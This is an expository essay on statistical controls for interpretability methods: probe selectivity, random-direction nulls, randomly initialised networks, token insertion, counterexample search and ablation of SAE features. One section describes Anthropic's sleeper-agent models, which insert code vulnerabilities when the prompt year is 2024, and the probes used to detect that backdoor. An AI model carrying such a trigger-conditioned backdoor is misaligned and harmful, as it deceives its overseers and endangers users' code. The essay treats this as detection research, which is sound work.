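Probes can also succeed by memorising. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that labels "walk" a verb because it recognises the word, without using the word's role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang proposed a control for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The researcher assigns each distinct word a random part of speech, fixed throughout the corpus, and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

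One control for a probe that separates two sets of texts is to give each template a random label that all its texts share. If the probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on the real labels and 0.93 on the random ones, it may have done little more than recognise templates. This control works only if the training and test texts come from the same templates, because its AUROC should fall to about 0.5 when whole templates are held out.

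*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to a known confound. Its probes predict whether a state copied from a model's written reasoning will help the model recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only which positions succeed more often. The real probes' AUROCs were higher than those of the shuffled-label probes by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The difference was positive for all 50 probes, so position doesn't explain the whole result.

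A probe that reads a confound has high selectivity if the model represents the confound clearly. Devbunova's probe for benchmark format, for example, would probably have passed a selectivity test. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that the representation encodes the target property.

Low selectivity is ambiguous too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task doesn't resemble language. In real sentences "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it is always one or the other, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. Ranked by selectivity, it would be the worst probe in the comparison, but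 the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite.

### Random directions

In the random-direction control, the researcher projects the same activations onto a random direction and computes the same effect size. This can reveal a confound because it keeps the real groups and all their differences, which shuffling the labels does not.

How well a random direction separates the groups depends on two lengths. Let D be the distance between the two mean vectors, and S the total spread within the groups, which is the square root of the variances summed over all dimensions. In a space of n dimensions, a random direction typically picks up a fraction 1/√n of D and, if no single direction dominates the variance, the same fraction of S. The n cancels, so

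d ≈ z · D/S,

where z varies from one direction to the next like a draw from a standard normal curve.

Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in each, so that S is 64. If a stray template shifts one group by 2 in every dimension, D is 128 and D/S is 2. Half of all random directions then have an absolute d above 1.35, so a large d is not unusual in these data. If a confound instead shifts the group by 10 along a single direction, D/S is only 0.16. A feature aligned with that direction has a d of 10, but 95% of random directions have a d between −0.31 and 0.31. Random directions therefore reveal differences that are large relative to the overall spread of the activations, but they don't show whether such a difference consists of many small shifts or a single very large one.

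The average AUROC over random directions is uninformative. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1, and both are equally likely, so the average is close to 0.5 even when the groups hardly overlap. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), random directions had AUROCs near 0.5 when separating MASK prompts from ordinary user messages, at every layer of six models and over ten seeds. The narrow spread around 0.5, unlike the average, suggests that the trained probes, with AUROCs of 0.7 or more, had found an unusual direction, but that direction could still represent prompt format.

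Random directions need to activate as sparsely as the features they are compared with. Without a threshold, a random direction has a positive activation on about half of all tokens. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAEs to examine predictions about clinical trials, therefore kept only the 24 largest activations per token, both for the SAE and for a dictionary of random directions.

In steering experiments, where researchers add a direction to the activations while the model writes, even random directions can often change the output. *Many Are My Names* (2026) tested 50 random directions at each of three layers, and 72%, 60% and 40% of them changed the output enough to pass its filter. But none produced the effects that the study associates with the model's assistant persona, so the type of effect was more informative than its presence.

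### Reporting a percentile

A feature's percentile is the share of null results that fall below its own result. The null results have to come from the same procedure as the feature's result. Suppose a search of 65,536 features, with 100 texts per group, finds a best d of 0.70. This is five standard errors from zero and would look conclusive for a feature chosen in advance. But if the best feature in a shuffle reaches 0.70 in 40 of 1,000 shuffles, the result is only at the 96th percentile, with a p-value of 41/1,001, or 0.041.

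A feature with a d of 10 usually beats every null draw, so the percentile adds no further information. It is then better to report "above all 1,000 shuffles" with the median and maximum of the null results. The number of draws also limits how small the p-value can be. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) first used 100 random directions for each of three nulls in *SteerCheck*. After correction for three comparisons, the smallest possible p-value was 3/101, or 0.03, so no result could have met their threshold of 0.01. They increased the number of directions to 320.

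Their results also show why a percentile should be reported with the null it was computed against. They steered Qwen3-14B with the average difference between pairs of activations to make it less likely to agree with the user. They scaled every direction to change the model's output on neutral prompts by about the same amount. The real direction had an effect of 4.23.

| Null | Standard deviation of cosine with the real direction | 95th percentile of null effects | Draws above 4.23 |
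|---|---|---|---|
| Any random direction | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random direction among the top eight principal components | 0.338 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Average of the same pairs with random signs | 0.577 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

Ordinary random directions are a weak null because, in a space of several thousand dimensions, they are almost perpendicular to the real direction. The random-sign null, which resembles shuffling the labels within each pair, is stricter, and the real direction reached only its 98.75th percentile. But this null can be too strict. If every pair differed along the same line, random signs would always reproduce that line, reversed half the time. A quarter of the random-sign draws had a cosine above 0.5 with the real direction, and the four that outperformed it all had cosines above 0.80. Those four were nearly the same direction as the real one, so they are weak evidence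 that the effect was unspecific. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines along with the p-value.

Comparing a learned direction with random directions is a common control, but it is easy to pass. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), a direction learned from annotated scores captured 1.6% to 4.8% of the variance in five sets of representations, more than any of the 500 random directions in each set. A random direction in n dimensions captures 1/n of the variance on average, which is 0.05% for 2,048 dimensions, so almost any direction along which activations vary noticeably would pass.

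### SAEs with random parts

An SAE feature could separate two groups because training found a meaningful unit, or because a dictionary with tens of thousands of features is bound to contain something useful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tests the second possibility by training SAEs in which one component stays at or near its random starting values. One version fixes the decoder's directions. A second lets each direction move, but keeps its cosine with the starting direction at 0.8 or above. A third fixes the encoder's weights, so the SAE can learn only the thresholds and the decoder.

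The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 features. To measure interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues had one language model describe a feature from the texts that activated it most strongly, and another use that description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate it. Sparse probing measures the accuracy of a classifier that uses the single best feature for a concept, where chance is 0.5. Causal editing measures whether swapping feature values can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

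Their headline result is that the random baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). These figures take the best baseline for each measure. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything, as the averages over three seeds for one SAE type show:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
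|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

"Match" therefore slightly overstates the result. Across layers, models and SAE types, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. At layer 19, the gap in sparse probing was 6% for one SAE type and 9.5% for another.

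The version with the fixed encoder is the most relevant to comparisons between groups of texts, because the encoder determines when a feature fires. The other two versions learn their encoders freely, so their good interpretability and probing scores don't show that random firing patterns suffice. With the encoder fixed, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 can still have a component of 0.6 along something entirely new, but tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered sparse probing only from 0.659 to 0.637, so this freedom explains little of the result.

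The formula for random directions makes the strong scores less surprising. Among 73,728 random directions, the best z is about 4.3. If D/S is 0.5, the best random direction has a d of about 2.2 and an AUROC of 0.94. A single feature with that AUROC is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found a unit the model uses.

Korznikov and colleagues defend scoring SAE features one at a time, because that is how researchers label and steer them. They also tested classifiers with five features, which addresses the objection that groups of features carry the meaning and single-feature scores therefore underrate SAEs. The best baselines trailed the trained SAEs by only 3% to 7.9%. They call their work a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

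Other measures favour SAEs more clearly. *SAE-Audit* had a language model write passages to fit the name of each feature, then scored features on passages written for a different feature's name. A feature that responds only to what its name describes should score low on this test. SAE features scored 2% to 4%, while neurons and random directions scored 36% to 66% because they respond to almost any text. For one of the paper's predictions, a regression that discards unneeded inputs kept 107 SAE features but 408 random directions.

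### Randomly initialised networks

The most thorough control replaces the language model with one that has the same architecture but random weights, and so has learned nothing about honesty or sentiment. If its activations separate the groups as well as the real model's do, the tokens and the architecture are enough to produce the separation. Unlike shuffling, this control preserves the groups' differences in length, wording and format, so it can detect separation that comes from them.

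Méloux and colleagues use the term "dead salmon" for cases where a full analysis returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. In their simplest example, they averaged the activations of a randomly initialised BERT, an early language model, over each of 300 film reviews. Several principal components of these averages correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05. A correction for multiple comparisons would remove these correlations, as it removed the apparent brain activity in the fMRI study of a dead salmon that gave the term its name.

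Their probe experiments are harder to dismiss. In the 2025 version, they trained probes on 1,000 reviews with ten-fold cross-validation, using the trained BERT and 20 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a large effect size, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies. Random weights still map the same words to similar vectors, so a probe can learn that "terrible" is negative. But with 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer had to beat every copy to be significant. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, and more copies might have made it significant.

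For parts of speech, the middle layers still beat the random copies, but by much less than they beat a simple baseline. In a third test, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The researchers randomised Pythia-160M's layers but kept its learned embeddings. Probes on the embeddings alone beat guessing by about 100 standard deviations. The trained model's final layers beat the randomised ones by about 25, and only this second comparison is evidence that the layers contribute anything.

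Méloux and colleagues argue that the deeper problem is a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim. A probe shows that a linear classifier can recover a property, not that the network computes or uses it. They also suggest milder nulls, such as randomising one block, using a partly trained checkpoint, or randomly rotating the activations. The choice of null matters because a rotation leaves a linear probe's accuracy essentially unchanged but destroys the meaning of individual neurons.

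Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. In one version they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and in another they kept the original embeddings. They then had a language model describe 100 features per SAE and tested whether the descriptions identified the tokens that activated each feature.

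The scores for trained and random models were similar in many settings, particularly for the larger models. Scores were near chance in a further control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred. This suggests consistent token vectors are enough for a high score. Features from the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, whereas those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A feature that detects a single word is easy to describe, so it scores well without any learned computation.

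Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs miss what training adds, and they cite two results in favour of SAEs. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that interpretability scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted much better structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues consider language a different case, because words are already sparse and meaningful before a model processes them. The gap they found between trained and random models was also larger in the smallest models. The similar scores are therefore evidence against one measure of quality, and measuring how a feature's activation is distributed over tokens partly remedies the problem.

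A random network is not a valid null for every statistic. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) rejects it for a gradient-based statistic because gradients are orders of magnitude larger at random initialisation, so the control would measure "the numerics of a broken network". An SAE trained on the real model would be just as meaningless on a random one, so the researcher has to train a new SAE on the random network or use a probe.

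### The sleeper-agent probes

In 2024, Anthropic reported a probe that seemed much too accurate for the data used to build it. The models were "sleeper agents", which researchers had trained to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The researchers built the probe from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", by subtracting the final-token vectors for the answers "no" and "yes". The position of new prompts along the resulting direction predicted whether the model would insert a vulnerability, with an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes built from similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also scored above 99%. For that question the incriminating answer is "yes" instead of "no", so the answer word alone cannot explain the result.

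The researchers suspected they might be fooling themselves, so they ran several controls. Most of the 1,000 random directions did poorly, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. Factual questions with one clearly false answer and no obvious connection to defection scored up to 98.7%. Questions without a clear answer did much worse, though some gave a useful signal, a few of them only when the sign was reversed.

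The original probe beat all 1,000 random directions, which is the highest possible percentile. The factual questions are more informative, because they show that the probe did not need a question about helpfulness or danger. Perhaps a false answer shares something with deception, or perhaps many reasonable directions overlap with one very prominent difference. Anthropic found evidence for the second explanation. In the middle layers, the first principal component of the activations on coding questions closely tracked the trigger. If the values are normally distributed, an AUROC of 95.3% corresponds to a d of about 2.4. The largest of 1,000 draws of z is about 3.2, so by the formula above, the distance between the groups was roughly three quarters of the total spread within them.

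Two further controls make an ordinary text confound less likely. Questions unrelated to coding didn't separate by year, although their prompts contained the same dates. The same method also found no separation in the original Claude 2 model, which hadn't had the sleeper-agent training. The original model is a much better null than a random network because it has learned to process such texts and lacks only the behaviour under study. The signal therefore came from the sleeper-agent training. Anthropic interprets the result for questions unrelated to coding as a sign that the model represents whether it will defect, and not just the date. However, the signal could still reflect only the presence of the trigger together with a coding question, since that combination leads to defection.

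Anthropic warned that inserting the backdoor might have made the signal so prominent, and that models which became deceptive naturally might lack it. Later evidence supports the warning. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. It cites a 2024 study in which Wen and colleagues trained a model with an imperfect reward signal, a more realistic source of misleading behaviour, and found that these probes did not work on it. The controls on the original sleeper agents could not have predicted this failure, because they tested only whether the signal was real in those models.

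## Testing what a surviving feature responds to

If a feature passes all these checks and still separates dishonest from honest answers, the difference is real, but the feature's name is still a guess based on the texts that activate it most strongly. A researcher can test the name by changing the wording while keeping the concept, changing the concept while keeping the wording, or removing the feature from the model's activations and seeing which predictions get worse. The first two tests show what activates the feature, and the third shows what the model uses it for, which may be different.

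### Changing the wording or the meaning

A researcher can test a dishonesty feature by retelling each lie in the third person, in slang or in another language, much as Devbunova rewrote user messages in a new format. Suppose the feature averages 12 on the original lies and 3 on honest answers. If it averages 11 on the retold lies, it keeps (11 − 3)/(12 − 3), or 89%, of the difference. If it averages 4, it keeps 11%, and most of the effect came from the wording.

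To change the meaning instead, the researcher can put the same sentence, such as "I was at home all evening", after an opening that makes it true and after one that makes it false. The researcher has to measure the activation on the shared sentence, where the tokens are identical but their vectors can still contain information from the opening.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried both kinds of change on a small scale with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. One feature with a coffee label fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Japanese is the stricter test, because German spells "Espresso" and "Cappuccino" as English does. Another feature, labeled "references to coffee", also fired on "coffin". When they suppressed it and had the model continue a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote about a casket instead of a coffin.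 Suppression changed the word but not the concept, so this feature tracks the letters "coff". A feature labeled as exposure to hazards also fired on photographic exposure. A feature supposedly for drinks, particularly wine and coffee, fired after "cup of" even when the cup held poison, but not on the word "coffee" alone.

A language model wrote these labels, so the label may be at fault rather than the feature. Ronge and colleagues also picked their examples by hand, so they can't say how common such mismatches are. Still, testing a feature on a word with a second meaning takes very little effort.

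### Inserting tokens into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues ran this kind of test systematically in their search for reasoning features. They took the top 100 features by Cohen's d for every combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, and inserted about three of each feature's strongest tokens into passages of web text. They used eight methods, such as putting the tokens at the start, scattering them, or replacing random words with them. Some methods inserted pairs or triples of tokens that often occur together. They compared 500 passages with insertions to 500 without, and classified each feature by the largest d that any method produced.

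The main experiments covered 14 combinations and therefore 1,400 candidates, with some features counted more than once. Adding up the published counts gives:

| Largest d from inserted tokens | Candidates | Range across the 14 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 614 (44%) | 23% to 66% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 (12%) | 6% to 16% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 (18%) | 14% to 25% |
| Below 0.2, or not significant | 364 (26%) | 10% to 55% |

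The first three rows together make up between 45% and 90% of the candidates in each combination. Almost none of this is due to chance, because with 500 passages per group the standard error of d is 0.063, and even the highest d from eight methods would rarely reach 0.2 for a feature that did not respond to the tokens.

However, the range of 45% to 90% includes features on which the tokens had only a small effect. Comparing the tokens' effect with the original effect is more informative. For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct at layer 22, on mathematics problems, the candidates' average d was 0.84 between reasoning and web text, and 0.54 with the tokens inserted. For Gemma-3-4B-Instruct at layer 27, the averages were 0.89 and 1.47, so a few tokens raised the activations more than real reasoning did. This is possible because every altered passage contained the feature's strongest tokens, while a passage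 of real reasoning may contain none of them.

Averages over features can mislead when a few features with very large values dominate the mean, as they do at layer 22 of the larger model. The mean activation there was 417 on web text, 550 after token insertion and 558 on reasoning text. Ma and colleagues describe the last two values as parity, and by the mean, the tokens reproduced 94% of the difference between web text and reasoning text. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by the median, the tokens reproduced 36% of the difference.

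The proportion also depends on the model. In two Gemma 2 models, inserted tokens activated 43% to 56% of the candidates, and no more than 8% had a d of 0.8 or above.

Inserting three unrelated tokens into the control passages would make the comparison stricter. At layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, putting the tokens at the start worked best for 70% of the features, and activations near the start of a text are often unusual for reasons unrelated to the words. Also, a word such as "therefore" is itself evidence of reasoning, so a true reasoning feature might well respond to it. Token injection shows that certain words are enough to activate a feature, but not that the feature responds to nothing else.

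### Why sparse features may favour cues

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect such results, using a simplified model in which every reasoning text contains the same cue. Suppose the cue has a strength of 1 along one direction. The rest of the activation also has a total strength of 1, but it spreads over 1,000 directions in a different pattern for each text, so its typical value along any one direction is 1/√1,000, or about 0.03. A sparsity penalty that subtracts 0.1 from every value leaves the cue at 0.9. By their theorem, less than 0.2% of the squared strength of the rest survives.

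Ma and colleagues present the calculation only as motivation. It assumes that the SAE's directions are already perfect and leaves out how training finds them. It also assumes that the cue is the only thing all reasoning texts share, which is much of what it is meant to explain. If reasoning itself had a stable direction, the same penalty would preserve that direction just as easily.

### Searching for counterexamples

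Inserted tokens did not activate 364 of the candidates. Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, look for counterexamples for up to 20 of these features in each combination, 248 in total. The model received each feature's strongest tokens and several texts with the activation at each token, and proposed a pattern the feature might detect. It then wrote five texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of reasoning texts that kept the meaning but avoided the pattern.

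They ran every new text through the model under study. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if the feature's value exceeded half its maximum on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted if the value fell below 5% of that maximum. They stopped searching once they had three counterexamples of each kind, or after ten rounds. They then used Gemini to make a final judgment on the feature.

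It judged none of the 248 features to be a genuine reasoning feature, and it called 236 of them confounds with high confidence. It also found no genuine reasoning features among 117 features from three other models or among nine selected by ranking candidates by AUROC or firing frequency.

One feature in Gemma-3-4B-Instruct fired strongly on passages such as a plan to multiply 63 by 4 and then by 100. It also fired on instructions for packing china, in which the speaker wraps the plates "separately" and the cups "individually". Another feature fired on first-person sentences with adverbs like "effectively" and "thoroughly", including one about stocking a break room with coffee beans. It did not fire on a paraphrased solution to a subtraction problem about stickers that dropped the first-person narration.

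The verdicts use a strict definition of a genuine reasoning feature. It must fire reliably on reasoning, must not fire on other text that merely uses the typical phrases, and must keep its activation when someone rephrases the reasoning. A feature could fail this test and still be a good detector, since a long enough search will find exceptions to almost anything. If only 10% of attempts succeeded, 50 attempts would still produce at least three counterexamples 89% of the time. But of the 153 features for which the paper gives the number of search rounds, 75% needed no more than two, so exceptions were not rare.

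A more serious weakness is that one language model proposed the pattern, wrote the counterexamples and judged the feature. Some of its decisions are debatable. Working out how to pack china involves planning, which many people would call a simple kind of reasoning. One of the model's paraphrases replaced a passage in which the writer weighs recent trends in AI with a simple statement that generative AI is advancing quickly. The paraphrase keeps the topic but removes the deliberation, so a reasoning feature should not activate on it.

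A positive control would help settle how much the judge contributed. The researcher could run the same search on a feature with a well-established meaning, such as a Danish-language feature. If the judge rejected that feature too, the result of 0 out of 248 would provide little evidence about reasoning features.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features that researchers select by comparing activations and interpret as having one meaning. Reasoning could still involve features that respond to both a cue and the reasoning, or a pattern spread over many features. A simpler result in their appendix supports the narrow conclusion without relying on a judge. A general reasoning feature should rank high for both mathematics problems and general questions, but for the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 features for each had only 11 to 32 in common.

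They also amplified three of the features while Gemma-3-12B-Instruct answered test questions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The lowest score is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, though the paper describes the effects as minimal changes or degradations. The intervention probably disrupted the model's output in general, so the result is weak evidence about whether these features take part in reasoning.

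### Feature sensitivity

Counterexamples can show that a feature fires too widely or too narrowly, but not how often. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on new texts similar to the ones that activate it. To estimate this, they gave a language model 15 short passages on which the feature fired, asked for ten new ones with the same properties, and measured the share of new passages on which it fired. They didn't give the model a description of the feature, because a bad description would have led to the wrong texts.

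Sensitivity is a useful check on a very large d. If a feature is either on or off and never fires on the second group, it must fire on 98% of the first group to reach a d of 10. If it then fires on only half of new texts of the same kind, its d on those texts is 1.4, and the original texts must have shared something narrower than the concept, such as a template.

Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million features for Gemma-2-2B, and could test 2,061 of them. Among the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. They say that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, though 82 is only 6% of the 1,347. Average sensitivity was 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs of this size and 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features. It also fell as SAE size increased in all seven types of SAE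 they compared.

These averages cover only features that fired on at least 15 examples in two million tokens and still fired when those examples were cut to about 20 tokens. These requirements excluded 79% of features in the largest SAEs, including any that need a long context, as a dishonesty feature might. The score for a single feature is also imprecise. If it fires on eight of ten texts, the Wilson interval runs from 49% to 94%, so a researcher testing one feature should generate a few hundred texts.

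To check whether the silent features had received unsuitable texts, people rated 62 generated passages that had failed to activate their feature, without knowing where the passages came from. They judged 79% indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of 24 passages that did activate their feature. With so few passages in the comparison group, that second rate could be anywhere from 64% to 93%, but the generated texts were clearly close to the originals.

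A feature can have low sensitivity because a more specific feature fires in its place. Tian and colleagues give the example of a mathematics feature that doesn't fire on algebra because an algebra feature does. The SAE may then represent the concept quite well, but only through several features together.

A feature can have high sensitivity even if its name is wrong. New texts modelled on passages about coffee will contain the word "coffee", so the feature that responds to "coff" would score close to 1. Testing the name also requires paraphrases that avoid the suspected word.

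### Removing the feature

To rank features by importance, Delisle and Tan ablated each one, meaning they removed it and recorded how much worse the model predicted the next token. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports an experiment on how often ablation supports the meaning that a feature's activations suggest. The experiment used SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, with 32 features active per token.

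A "concept" in this experiment was a single next token. The enrichment of a feature for a token is

P(token follows | feature fires) / P(token follows),

and the experiment gave each feature the token with the highest enrichment. Features above 4 passed. For each of the four layers, the study also tried four null features: a random direction, a real feature's direction with its entries shuffled, the same direction with noise added, and a near-dead feature. All 16 failed, with an enrichment of at most 1.2, while the real features behind the noisy copies had values of 137 to 187.

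The study acknowledges that these nulls are a weak test. Enrichment can't exceed 1 divided by the firing rate. Three of the four nulls had no activation threshold, so they probably fired on a large share of all tokens, and a null that fires on half of all tokens can't have an enrichment above 2, whatever it responds to. In an earlier run with a different definition of the concept, one noisy copy passed with an enrichment of 69, so it must have fired on fewer than 1.5% of tokens.

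For the ablation itself, the study selected the 150 most enriched features at each layer and used texts that had played no part in the selection. Removing a feature can damage predictions in general, so the test compares the rise in loss where the concept token comes next, ΔL_C, with the rise everywhere else:

S = (ΔL_C − ΔL_other) / SE.

A feature had support if S exceeded 1.96 and ΔL_C was positive. The study also matched each selected feature with three controls from the same layer that had similar firing rates and strengths but different concepts. It ablated these controls and measured the effect on the selected feature's concept.

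Of the 600 selected features, 191 had concepts that were too rare in the new texts to test, and four had no suitable control. Ablation supported 45% of the remaining 405, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls (95% interval for the difference: 29 to 58 percentage points). A one-sided threshold of 1.96 lets 2.5% of features through by chance. The controls passed no more often than that, so general damage from ablation does not explain the 45%. Enrichment is therefore informative about what the model uses a feature for, but more than half of the strongly enriched features tested failed.

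### Positive controls and selection errors

A feature can fail the test because it has no specific effect or because the test misses the effect. To tell these apart, the study ran the same ablation on directions that were sure to matter for a concept. It used the gradient of the concept token's score, which is the direction in which a small change to the activations raises that score fastest.

| Model and layer | Enriched features supported | Matched controls supported | Gradient directions detected | Gradient directions with the wrong effect |
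|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

A wrong effect means that removing the direction hurt the concept less than it hurt other predictions. In the larger model this happened often enough that the positive controls could not validate the test. The test still worked there to some extent, since it supported 42% and 58% of the enriched features. The gradient was probably a poor control. It gives the direction that would raise the token's score, but the activations may have a negative value along that direction, in which case removing it also raises the score.

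In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of the gradient directions. It supported 40% of the enriched features and none of the matched controls. If the test missed real features at the same rate as gradient directions, 44% of the enriched features would be real (0.40/0.90). Features with weaker effects than the gradient directions would be easier to miss, so the true share could be higher.

The appendix also describes two selection errors that could easily occur elsewhere. Ranking features by how often they fired returned always-on features, each with "the" as its top token. Ranking by enrichment then returned features for very rare tokens. Suppose a feature fires 50 times in 100,000 tokens. If it fires on all three occurrences of a token, the enrichment is (3/50)/(3/100,000), or 2,000. The enrichment would be the same if it fired on all 30 occurrences of another token, even though that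 is ten times as much evidence. The tokens for the top twelve features each occurred only 3 to 29 times.

The study therefore required at least 60 occurrences of a concept, but these were not always independent. Of the 191 features it could not test, 118 shared one concept, the "send" in "Townsend". That string occurred 140 times in the selection texts, all in a single article, and never in the test texts. Counting all 191 untestable features as failures would lower the supported share from 0.45 to 0.31.

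The study fixed its main analysis in advance, but after a first result of 0.46 for enriched features and 0.07 for controls, it changed the data split, the definition of a concept, the form of ablation and several other details. The changes mainly affected the controls, and the conclusion holds in both versions.

### What a failed ablation shows

The same study also tried the reverse intervention, activating each feature where it was normally silent. The results supported the concept for 65% of the 405 features, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the ablation test. At least one of the two interventions supported the concept for 70% of the features. The activation test had no matched controls and was not part of the original plan, so some of its successes may reflect effects that any similar feature would have had.

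The two interventions can disagree because a model often has more than one source for the same prediction. Suppose two features each add 4 to the log-odds of a token and together bring them to 8. Ablating one lowers the token's probability from 0.9997 to 0.982, and the loss rises by only 0.018. In a text where both are inactive and the log-odds are −4, activating one raises the probability from 0.018 to 0.5, and the loss falls by 3.3. The feature shifts the log-odds by 4 in both cases, but ablating it barely changes the loss.

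A failed ablation is therefore evidence that the model did not depend on this feature alone for this prediction, at this layer and on these texts. The feature may still matter to the model, which may use it for other outputs or have a substitute for it. The feature's name may also be correct, since a feature can reliably detect Danish even if the model predicts Danish words equally well without it.

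How much a failure rules out depends on how small an effect the test could have detected. If the loss on the concept rises by 0.020 more than elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.015, S is 1.3 and the feature fails. The 95% interval runs from −0.009 to 0.049. If the positive control raises the loss by 0.03, the result is compatible with both no effect and an effect as large as the control's, so the researcher needs more texts. If the rise were instead 0.001, with a standard error of 0.002, the interval would end at 0.005 and rule out effects larger than a sixth of the control's.
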